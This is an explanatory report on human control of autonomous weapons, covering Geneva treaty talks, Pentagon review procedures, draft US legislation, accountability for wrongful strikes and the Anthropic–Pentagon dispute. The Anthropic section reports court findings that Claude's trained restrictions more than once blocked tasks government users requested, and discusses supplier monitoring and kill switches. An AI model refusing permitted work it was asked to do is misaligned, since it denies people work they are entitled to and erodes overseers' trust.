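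The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't be aimed at military targets alone. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017. In 2023 the group received a mandate to draft elements of an instrument, leaving open whether the instrument would be binding.

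Much of the argument has been about the phrase "human control". At the experts' session in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", covering a weapon from design through use. The American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point.

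Good faith and care describe how a person behaves, while control also depends on the weapon. A commander could act with good faith and care by studying the weapon honestly and launching it carefully, even if it then did something nobody could foresee or stop. But if people can't predict or limit what a weapon does, they don't control it. The qualifier "context-appropriate" softens the control requirement, because states would still decide how much control each situation needs.

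The United States defends its phrase with the same argument it uses for "appropriate" in its own directive, that no single threshold can suit every weapon. The Lieber Institute article acknowledges that this flexibility has operational advantages, but warns that the American standard could become "more formal than substantive" without minimum review procedures, systems that are easier to explain, and tighter control for high-risk functions.

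In early September 2026, the experts reached consensus on a report setting out elements for an instrument. The United States and Russia had first removed a provision for a person to verify targets, according to 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"*, which cites the Washington Post. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* describes the provision as a pre-strike check on targets identified by AI, and reports that the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text. The provision would have required human judgment close to the moment of attack, where the American and British standards are least specific.

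### The November 2026 Review Conference

In October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. The convention's five-yearly Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Russia immediately blocked the agenda by objecting to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

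Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. According to the summary in Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»*, Russia, the United States and Israel called the demands premature and excessive. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany, but not Britain, had earlier joined 40 other states in declaring the draft rules ready for negotiation. Agreeing to negotiate a text doesn't commit a state to making it law.

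Russia says humanitarian law already governs these weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. China's position is less clear. A month after abstaining in New York, it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Guardian's report. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, told reporters that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China can sound open to a treaty as long as other states are blocking it.

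The conference, which ended early on November 21, gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They will consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In 2028 they will recommend a legal form for the instrument, possibly a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate one.

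### For and against a binding treaty

The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The first ban would turn the idea of control into a legal limit, while the second would apply however good the oversight was. An earlier draft of the experts' text did not ban weapons that target people, and the British group Article 36 wrote in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that this was unlikely to change soon.

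Supporters of a treaty also argue that time is short. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned before the conference that these weapons could become entrenched in military practice before any law restrained them. According to War on the Rocks, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first such deaths documented in that war. The UN human rights office fears that, without a ban, weapons that target people will spread to armed groups and criminals.

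Opponents of a treaty reply that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters most. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. This is true, but the law doesn't specify how far in advance of an attack someone can make these judgments, or how well they must understand the weapon. Supporters want a treaty partly to settle those questions.

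The United States also argues that fixed standards would hold back its forces against enemies who ignore them. This argument is stronger against a treaty made elsewhere than against a protocol to this convention, because the parties could not adopt a protocol unless Russia accepted it. Campaigners have suggested negotiating at the General Assembly if talks under the convention fail. No single state could block a treaty there, but the countries most likely to use these weapons could refuse to join.

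The Stockholm institute SIPRI (2025) found that states' positions on a treaty on autonomous weapons were more nuanced than for or against, and that they had some common ground. It also warned that the talks might be missing a chance to connect with wider discussions of military AI. Even a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would probably not cover software that recommends targets to a person.

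### The standards compared

| Standard | Whose | Binding? | Weapons only or all military AI? | Before or during action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (Directive 3000.09) | United States | Yes, within the Defense Department | Weapons only | Mainly before |
| Meaningful human control through context-appropriate human involvement (JSP 936) | United Kingdom | Yes, within the ministry, though projects can adapt some requirements | Nearly all military AI | Both, with no minimum during action |
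| Appropriate levels of judgment and care | NATO | No | All military AI | Not specified |
| Context-appropriate human judgment and control | Proposal backed by many states in Geneva | Not in force | Autonomous weapons only | Both |
| Good faith human judgement and care | US proposal in Geneva | Not in force | Autonomous weapons only | Not specified |
| Bans on unpredictable weapons and those that target people, with limits on the rest | Red Cross proposal | Not in force; would be binding | Autonomous weapons only | Bans apply before; limits could apply to both |
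| Instrument due from the 2027–2028 talks | Parties to the convention | Undecided | Autonomous weapons only | Undecided |

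## How do governments enforce the requirements?

No treaty yet requires human control of autonomous weapons, so enforcement depends on governments checking themselves. The United States publishes enough of its procedure to show how it would apply to the loitering munition described earlier, which searches a set area for an hour and attacks the first air-defence launcher it recognises. Several people could stop the weapon between the army's first contract and the first launch, and others could act afterwards.

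| Who can act | What triggers the check | What the public sees | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office and its service | Design and contract work begin | Budget lines and some contract notices | The weapon can enter development without the right checks |
| Legal reviewers | A service plans to buy or modify a weapon | Usually nothing | The purchase breaches department policy |
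| Senior officials | A service submits the weapon, before development and again before fielding | No routine publication | Commanders may not use the weapon, unless the deputy secretary has waived the review |
| Network and safety officials | A unit wants to connect or use the system | Usually nothing | The unit lacks permission to operate it |
| Commander | Each mission | Rarely the rules of engagement | The commander answers to superiors and military law |
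| Inspector general | A complaint, a request or the office's own choice | Many reports, some with secret parts removed | Nothing stops, because no weapon needs this check |
| Congress | Yearly bills, and reports that the law requires | Bills, hearings and some reports | If the department withholds a required report, Congress can withhold money |
| Courts | A prosecution or lawsuit | Most civil rulings | No judge examines the strike |

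The army's programme office, which manages the contract, would normally judge first whether the munition needs the senior review. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, acquisition rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon will advise a service that asks. But the services submit their own weapons for review, and the directive doesn't specifically assign anyone to check the exemptions they claim. If the office recorded the munition as semi-autonomous because operators would usually pick the launcher themselves, the senior officials might never hear of it.

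In the legal review, lawyers assess whether the weapon would be lawful in its intended use. The services must also review modifications, but it is hard to say what counts as a modification to software. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia to review new weapons. According to The Cove, legal scholars are debating whether decision-support systems need another review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. Without another review, officers could end up relying on a different model from the one lawyers approved.

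Other officials must approve the munition's connection to military networks and the safety of its explosives. They can delay the munition, but their job isn't to judge whether an operator has enough time to think. The commander is the last person who can reliably stop this munition, because nobody can recall it after launch.

The directive doesn't set a penalty for skipping any of these steps. An officer who ignored it might face ordinary military discipline, but only if a superior chose to act. The directive applies to the inspector general's office but gives it no task. The inspector general can still investigate under general powers, but can only recommend changes. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a U.S. Senate draft of the yearly defence authorisation act, has a section on implementing the inspector general's recommendations about the welfare of military working dogs. Congress wouldn't need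 to legislate on this if the recommendations were binding.

Courts rarely get involved. A court-martial can try a service member for a crime, but usually needs proof of what that person knew or intended. Civil suits over military strikes usually fail. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The judges held that it was up to the president and Congress to decide whether the attack was justified.

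### How many weapons have gone through senior review?

There is little public evidence of enforcement. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service found no weapons that had been reviewed, and its March 2026 primer gives no count of reviews or waivers. According to the primer, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them.

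Congress should have more information, because the defence secretary must send its defence committees a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. From this report and the notice of each waiver, members should be able to learn which weapons officials approved and which had their review waived. They might not learn about a weapon that a service had wrongly recorded as exempt.

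Outsiders would struggle to interpret a low number of approvals even if the Pentagon published one. It could mean that officials refuse most weapons, or that the services describe their weapons as semi-autonomous and never submit them. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many weapons the services had submitted, how many the officials had refused or waived, and how often the services had claimed each exemption. The Pentagon could probably release those totals without revealing how any weapon works.

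Congress may soon press harder for this information. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the committees and their subpoena power on January 3. Adam Smith, in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has made oversight of the department the top priority for the committee's Democrats. He wants more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee, according to law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026). But contractors may become a less direct source. President Trump has directed them to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

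### The counter-drone memo

On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for equipment that detects and stops drones. ExecutiveGov reports that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, won't need an extensive review. Anyone who rejects a request must submit a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's hub for counter-drone work. If an approving office hasn't responded within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office.

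The memo also allows interim approvals when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, so a unit can start using a system while officials finish the longer-term paperwork. In a corrected version dated November 5, Hegseth instructed senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

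The Pentagon has good reasons to hurry. Unauthorised drones have been appearing over American bases and other sensitive sites, reportedly sometimes in coordinated swarms, and officials fear that foreign powers are using them for surveillance. A base that waits months for a jammer is exposed the whole time, and officials who consider only the harm a weapon might do when deciding whether to approve it will overlook that risk. Some of the delay also has little benefit, such as repeated safety reviews of the same system for the same use, which the memo bars unless a material change has created new risk. Signed refusals could improve accountability, because a superior can examine the reasons and challenge them.

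The memo may make it much easier to approve a weapon than to refuse one. A lawyer who refuses must defend the decision to a task force that exists to get counter-drone equipment into use. ExecutiveGov's account doesn't mention an equivalent requirement for a lawyer who approves. Ten days may be plenty for a jammer that resembles ones the lawyers have already reviewed, but very little for a gun that picks its own targets near a town. The ten days start only when the lawyers have enough information, so much will depend on who decides when that is.

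The department says the memo doesn't change the rules on the operational use of counter-drone systems. Commanders therefore need the same authority to fire as before, and Directive 3000.09 still applies. But many counter-drone weapons are already exempt from the directive's senior review under its exceptions for defensive systems. For these weapons, much of the scrutiny before use comes from the legal and safety reviews, and the memo speeds up both.

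The September version sent completed legal reviews to a deputy general counsel who supports the Pentagon's unmanned-systems programmes. The corrected version sends them to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser. Hegseth also removed a line about coordinating fielding reviews with the deputy general counsel's help. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the changes to Vincent.

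### One command to buy and use drones

The Autonomous Warfare Command, planned for October 2027, is part of the same push for speed. Hegseth argues that cheap, mass-produced drones can defeat expensive older weapons, and that scattered programmes have kept the US military from adopting enough of them. The project to create the command is named after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

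The main question for enforcement is how much power to give one organisation. The armed services usually develop and buy weapons, and combatant commanders use them, so two separate organisations have a chance to object. A command with "service-like authorities" could do both jobs, and its leaders would be under pressure to show that it was delivering drones quickly. But specialists in one command may understand autonomy better than programme offices spread across the services, and Congress would have one commander to question when something went wrong.

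The Pentagon plans to consult Congress on the command's powers by December 31 and to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. Setting up a new unified combatant command requires a law. If Congress doesn't pass one, the project's leaders wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The department could therefore create something close to the command without Congress's approval, although it would still need money.

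*Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up money was meant to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. On December 5, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that a large defence reconciliation bill was probably no longer viable, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*. The Senate's authorisation bill would permit a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether the final bill will.

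### Human judgment as a legal duty

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 authorisation act that would turn much of the directive into law. Personnel would have a legal duty to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the systems themselves would need:

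- supervision by human operators, with enough data to monitor the system;
- a way to intervene or end an attack;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The department would also have to keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

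A law would be harder to remove than a directive. The defence secretary can change the directive, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review it requires, but only Congress can repeal a law. Congress could also attach penalties to a law. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet objectives that Congress has set. Congress could impose a similar restriction until the Pentagon opens the incident repository.

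The law would still inherit the directive's vagueness, because the draft doesn't detail what appropriate human judgment would look like, as NOTUS found.

The requirement for a means of intervention could matter more, depending on its exact wording. The committee took much of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which requires a way to intervene during a mission only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". If the committee kept those qualifiers, the army could argue that its munition complies, because a weapon built to work without a radio link can't receive commands in flight. Otherwise, it would probably be illegal to field a weapon that nobody can recall.

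Kelly's bill is stricter than the committee's proposal about who approves a weapon. It would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before it could be fielded. The committee would instead write the existing senior review into law and require the testing office, which faces deep budget cuts, to ensure that systems work as expected.

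The House narrowly passed its own bill on July 22. The bill would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The version that left committee in June also included a framework for deploying AI models faster, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports. Neither article mentions a legal requirement for human judgment. Incident reporting probably has the best chance of reaching the final law, since both chambers want some form of it.

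There was no final law in early December. The Senate had not debated its bill since July 14, when a vote to begin debate fell short of the 60 needed. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran. Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise, and Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle it together with defence funding, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, both bills expire. That might only delay the human-judgment provisions, because they largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

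### Accountability after harm

Suppose the munition mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher and kills its crew. Military lawyers might first consider command responsibility, the rule that commanders can be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. It applies if the commander knew about the crimes or had information that should have revealed them, but didn't take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. Articles 86 and 87 of the first Additional Protocol set out the underlying duties. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but command responsibility is also part of customary law, which binds all states.

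The rule fits this case badly. Software isn't a subordinate in the legal sense and can't commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person under the commander committed one. The operator who launched the munition as ordered, believing that it would hit a launcher, probably committed no crime. If no subordinate committed a crime, the commander can't be held responsible under this rule.

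Prosecutors could instead charge the commander over the decision to attack, but they would still have to prove what the commander knew. If the commander had read a test report warning that the munition confused crane lorries with launchers, and launched beside a building site anyway, prosecutors might have a case. If no test had included a crane lorry and the area looked empty, the commander could honestly say that nobody had foreseen the mistake. The less predictable a weapon is, the easier this defence is to make. It shouldn't excuse a commander who knew the weapon was unpredictable and used it near civilians, but prosecutors would need evidence of what the commander had learned about its limits.

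Decision-support systems cause a similar problem, even when a person approves each strike. In The Cove's hypothetical case, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has never met the partner country's analysts, who spent 16 hours building the picture of the target. The essay treats the commander as responsible for a recommendation they didn't build and can't fully audit. If the strike hit the wrong house, a court would have to decide what the commander should have noticed in 90 seconds. Convicting the commander could be unfair, but if nobody else were answerable either, the promise that people stay responsible would mean little.

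Ordinary data errors can divide responsibility in the same way. During the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to NOTUS, the school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Neither report establishes that AI chose the target. Still, an officer who approves such a strike may have no reason to doubt the label, and the person who should have corrected it did not decide to attack. The Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike.

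Accountability is possible without a criminal conviction. The armed forces can discipline an officer for carelessness, and a state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. But discipline depends on the officer's superiors, and compensation usually depends on the government admitting fault.

Better records would make it harder to claim that a mistake was unforeseeable. The Cove's essay proposes that after an AI-derived strike, units record which model made the recommendation, its confidence level and what people did to verify the recommendation. Kelly's bill would also require reports when a system selected the wrong target but nobody fired. A commander who received a report that the munition had confused crane lorries with launchers could no longer claim ignorance of the problem. But if the reports stayed with the engineers, commanders could repeat the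 mistake and still say they had no way to know. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to share appropriate findings across the department.

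## Can AI suppliers enforce limits on military use?

The checks described so far mostly depend on the government policing itself. Companies that build AI models have some power from outside the government, because they can refuse to sell a model or attach conditions to the sale. Anthropic, an American AI company, tried to hold the Pentagon to two such conditions in 2025 and 2026. It could negotiate them before handing over a model but had almost no way to enforce them afterwards.

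### What a supplier can see and stop

A supplier can limit use by setting terms in the contract, training the model accordingly, or monitoring customers and cutting off those who break the rules. Anthropic does all three with commercial customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how much weaker these controls are on Pentagon systems, which run Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model.

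A contract can forbid a use in precise terms, but on these systems the supplier has to trust the military to comply. Anthropic can't enforce its usage policy technically, and it can't see what personnel ask Claude or what they do with the answers. It would learn of a breach only if someone reported it, probably after the harm was done.

If a supplier trains a model to refuse certain requests, the model will still refuse them on a classified network, even if no one is monitoring it. But a request may not show how the answer will be used. If an analyst asks the model to rank twenty photographs of vehicles by how closely each resembles a rocket launcher, the model can't determine whether an officer will study the ranking or a drone will attack the first vehicle on it. A refusal broad enough to prevent the drone attack would also keep the officer from getting the ranking. Refusals can also affect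 customers the supplier didn't intend to restrict. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

A classified network affects monitoring the most. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't change what the model does, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic also can't alter or shut down a model once it is in place. To change Claude, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic could withhold the next version, but the current one would keep running.

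### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

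That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude couldn't yet conduct it reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. For the surveillance limit, the company argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Amodei wrote in an email to the Pentagon that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the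 military runs operations.

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

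Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The department then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Officials cited two episodes as reasons for distrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this second episode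 to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop it.

The complaint about the phone call is more serious. The arrangement would have involved a company executive in some military decisions, and a commander with minutes to act couldn't depend on someone answering.

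### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that it was aimed at covert acts, not at openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

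The government's technical case had changed. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a new version. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings outsiders can't fully inspect.

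Lin also faulted the procedure. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no evidence that anyone had considered milder measures. On March 4, the day Anthropic was notified of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here".

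The ruling doesn't give suppliers a right to limit military use. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor. But it can't use this law to punish a company for refusing its terms and explaining why in public.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 supply-chain security law that defines risk more broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers the chance that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it. The majority didn't doubt that Anthropic's motives were good, but on this reading motives don't matter.

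The majority worried most that a model might fail in the middle of an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority thought the risk remained, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one. The judges left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks, and accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of every use. Unlike Lin, they found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the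 company's views on AI safety.

The worry about failure is partly reasonable. Tests can't cover every situation, so a trained refusal could first appear during a mission, even if Anthropic hadn't changed the model since delivery. But other companies' models can refuse too. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description would apply equally to Claude's replacement. The two contract terms at the centre of the dispute can't shut anything down.

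Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, Congress didn't mean the law to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the majority's reasoning would also apply to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off the government for not paying its bills.

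Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government was also expected to appeal Lin's ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

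For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

### What can other suppliers' terms add?

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", but his remark is weak evidence because he runs a rival company that had just lost the Pentagon's business. Hegseth's January policy is better evidence of what other suppliers can obtain. It applies to any contract for AI services, so new agreements with OpenAI or Google should contain the same "any lawful use" language, and any safeguards in them must be consistent with it.

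A company could accept that language but add a promise that its model won't direct weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This would be weaker than Anthropic's limit, though it sounds similar. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, so the promise would rule out very little that the Pentagon hadn't already ruled out. It would also weaken if the Pentagon loosened the directive.

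Such a term would still let the company sue if the Pentagon broke its own policy, provided the company found out. It would be more useful if it locked in the rules in force at signing, or if the company ran the model on its own servers and could see how people used it. Anthropic could not see how people used its model.

Under "any lawful use" contracts, the Pentagon's own lawyers also make the first judgment about what is lawful. The Senate's draft defence bill could make the law they apply stricter by making human judgment a legal duty. If the bill passed, every such contract would allow fewer uses without any company having to renegotiate.

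### NSPM-11's supplier clause

Three months after the designation, President Trump addressed the power of AI suppliers in general in a White House memorandum, NSPM-11. It orders defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies can meet this requirement through contracts or "other means".

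The clause is about capability, so a company could violate it without intending to interfere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* sums it up as a ban on "kill switches". As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

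The clause's effect on trained refusals is less clear. A refusal could count as the supplier preventing the model's use. But if the supplier disclosed the refusals and the Pentagon accepted them before deployment, the government would have known and approved, so the clause might still allow them. A supplier would find it much harder to keep a contractual right to suspend service after a breach if it also had the technical means to cut off service.

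There are good reasons to ban kill switches. An enemy who broke into the supplier's network could use one, and commanders can't base plans on software that someone else may turn off. But the approval requirement could slow repairs, because a supplier that discovered its model was misreading a type of vehicle would need the government's agreement before replacing the model.

### Who should set the limits?

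The main argument for government control is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither has the same power over a company's executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a firm can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A company can also change its limits after appointing a new chief executive or having a bad financial year. Amodei accepted much of this, and wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

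The argument for having suppliers enforce limits is that the company that trained a model has seen it fail in ways a buyer may not think to test for. The Pentagon does its own testing, but its responsible AI division is short of staff. However, although Anthropic knows how Claude behaves, it doesn't know what the Pentagon is using Claude for on a classified network.

This makes Anthropic's two limits quite different. How much surveillance Americans should accept is a political question, and a company has no special standing to answer it, even if Congress has been slow to do so. Anthropic does have some of the best evidence on whether Claude can reliably choose targets, which is partly a factual question. The Pentagon could use that evidence without giving anyone a veto, by requiring suppliers to disclose known failures and officials to respond in writing before they approve a use.

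That would work only if suppliers were willing to report bad news. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage debate among the people who best understand the technology. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority in the appeals ruling found it significant that Anthropic had expressed concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy. A cautious supplier may therefore keep its doubts about a model to itself.

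A supplier can still refuse to sell, which is the only limit it can enforce without seeing how its system is used on a classified network. The effect of refusing depends on whether a competitor will sell instead. The Pentagon, for example, had a deal with OpenAI a day after Anthropic refused.

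## How well do people supervise fast automated systems?

A supplier can't see what the military does with its model on a classified network, so the people most likely to catch a wrong output are the officers and analysts who use it. Whether they catch it depends on how people behave when a machine is usually right and time is short. Researchers have studied this behavior for decades, mostly outside the military. Experiments with soldiers are rare, and most of what the public knows about real military errors comes from a few inquiries and a lot of anonymous testimony.

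### How supervision fails

Automation bias can lead people to act wrongly on a machine's output, or to do nothing when they should act. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose software marks a crane lorry as a rocket launcher. An officer who approves the strike even though the video shows a crane makes an error of commission. Suppose instead that the software correctly marks a launcher but misses the school beside it. An officer who doesn't check the area around the launcher because no warning appeared makes an error of omission.

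Both errors arise because checking takes effort. When a machine is nearly always right, people start to rely on its output instead of looking at the evidence.

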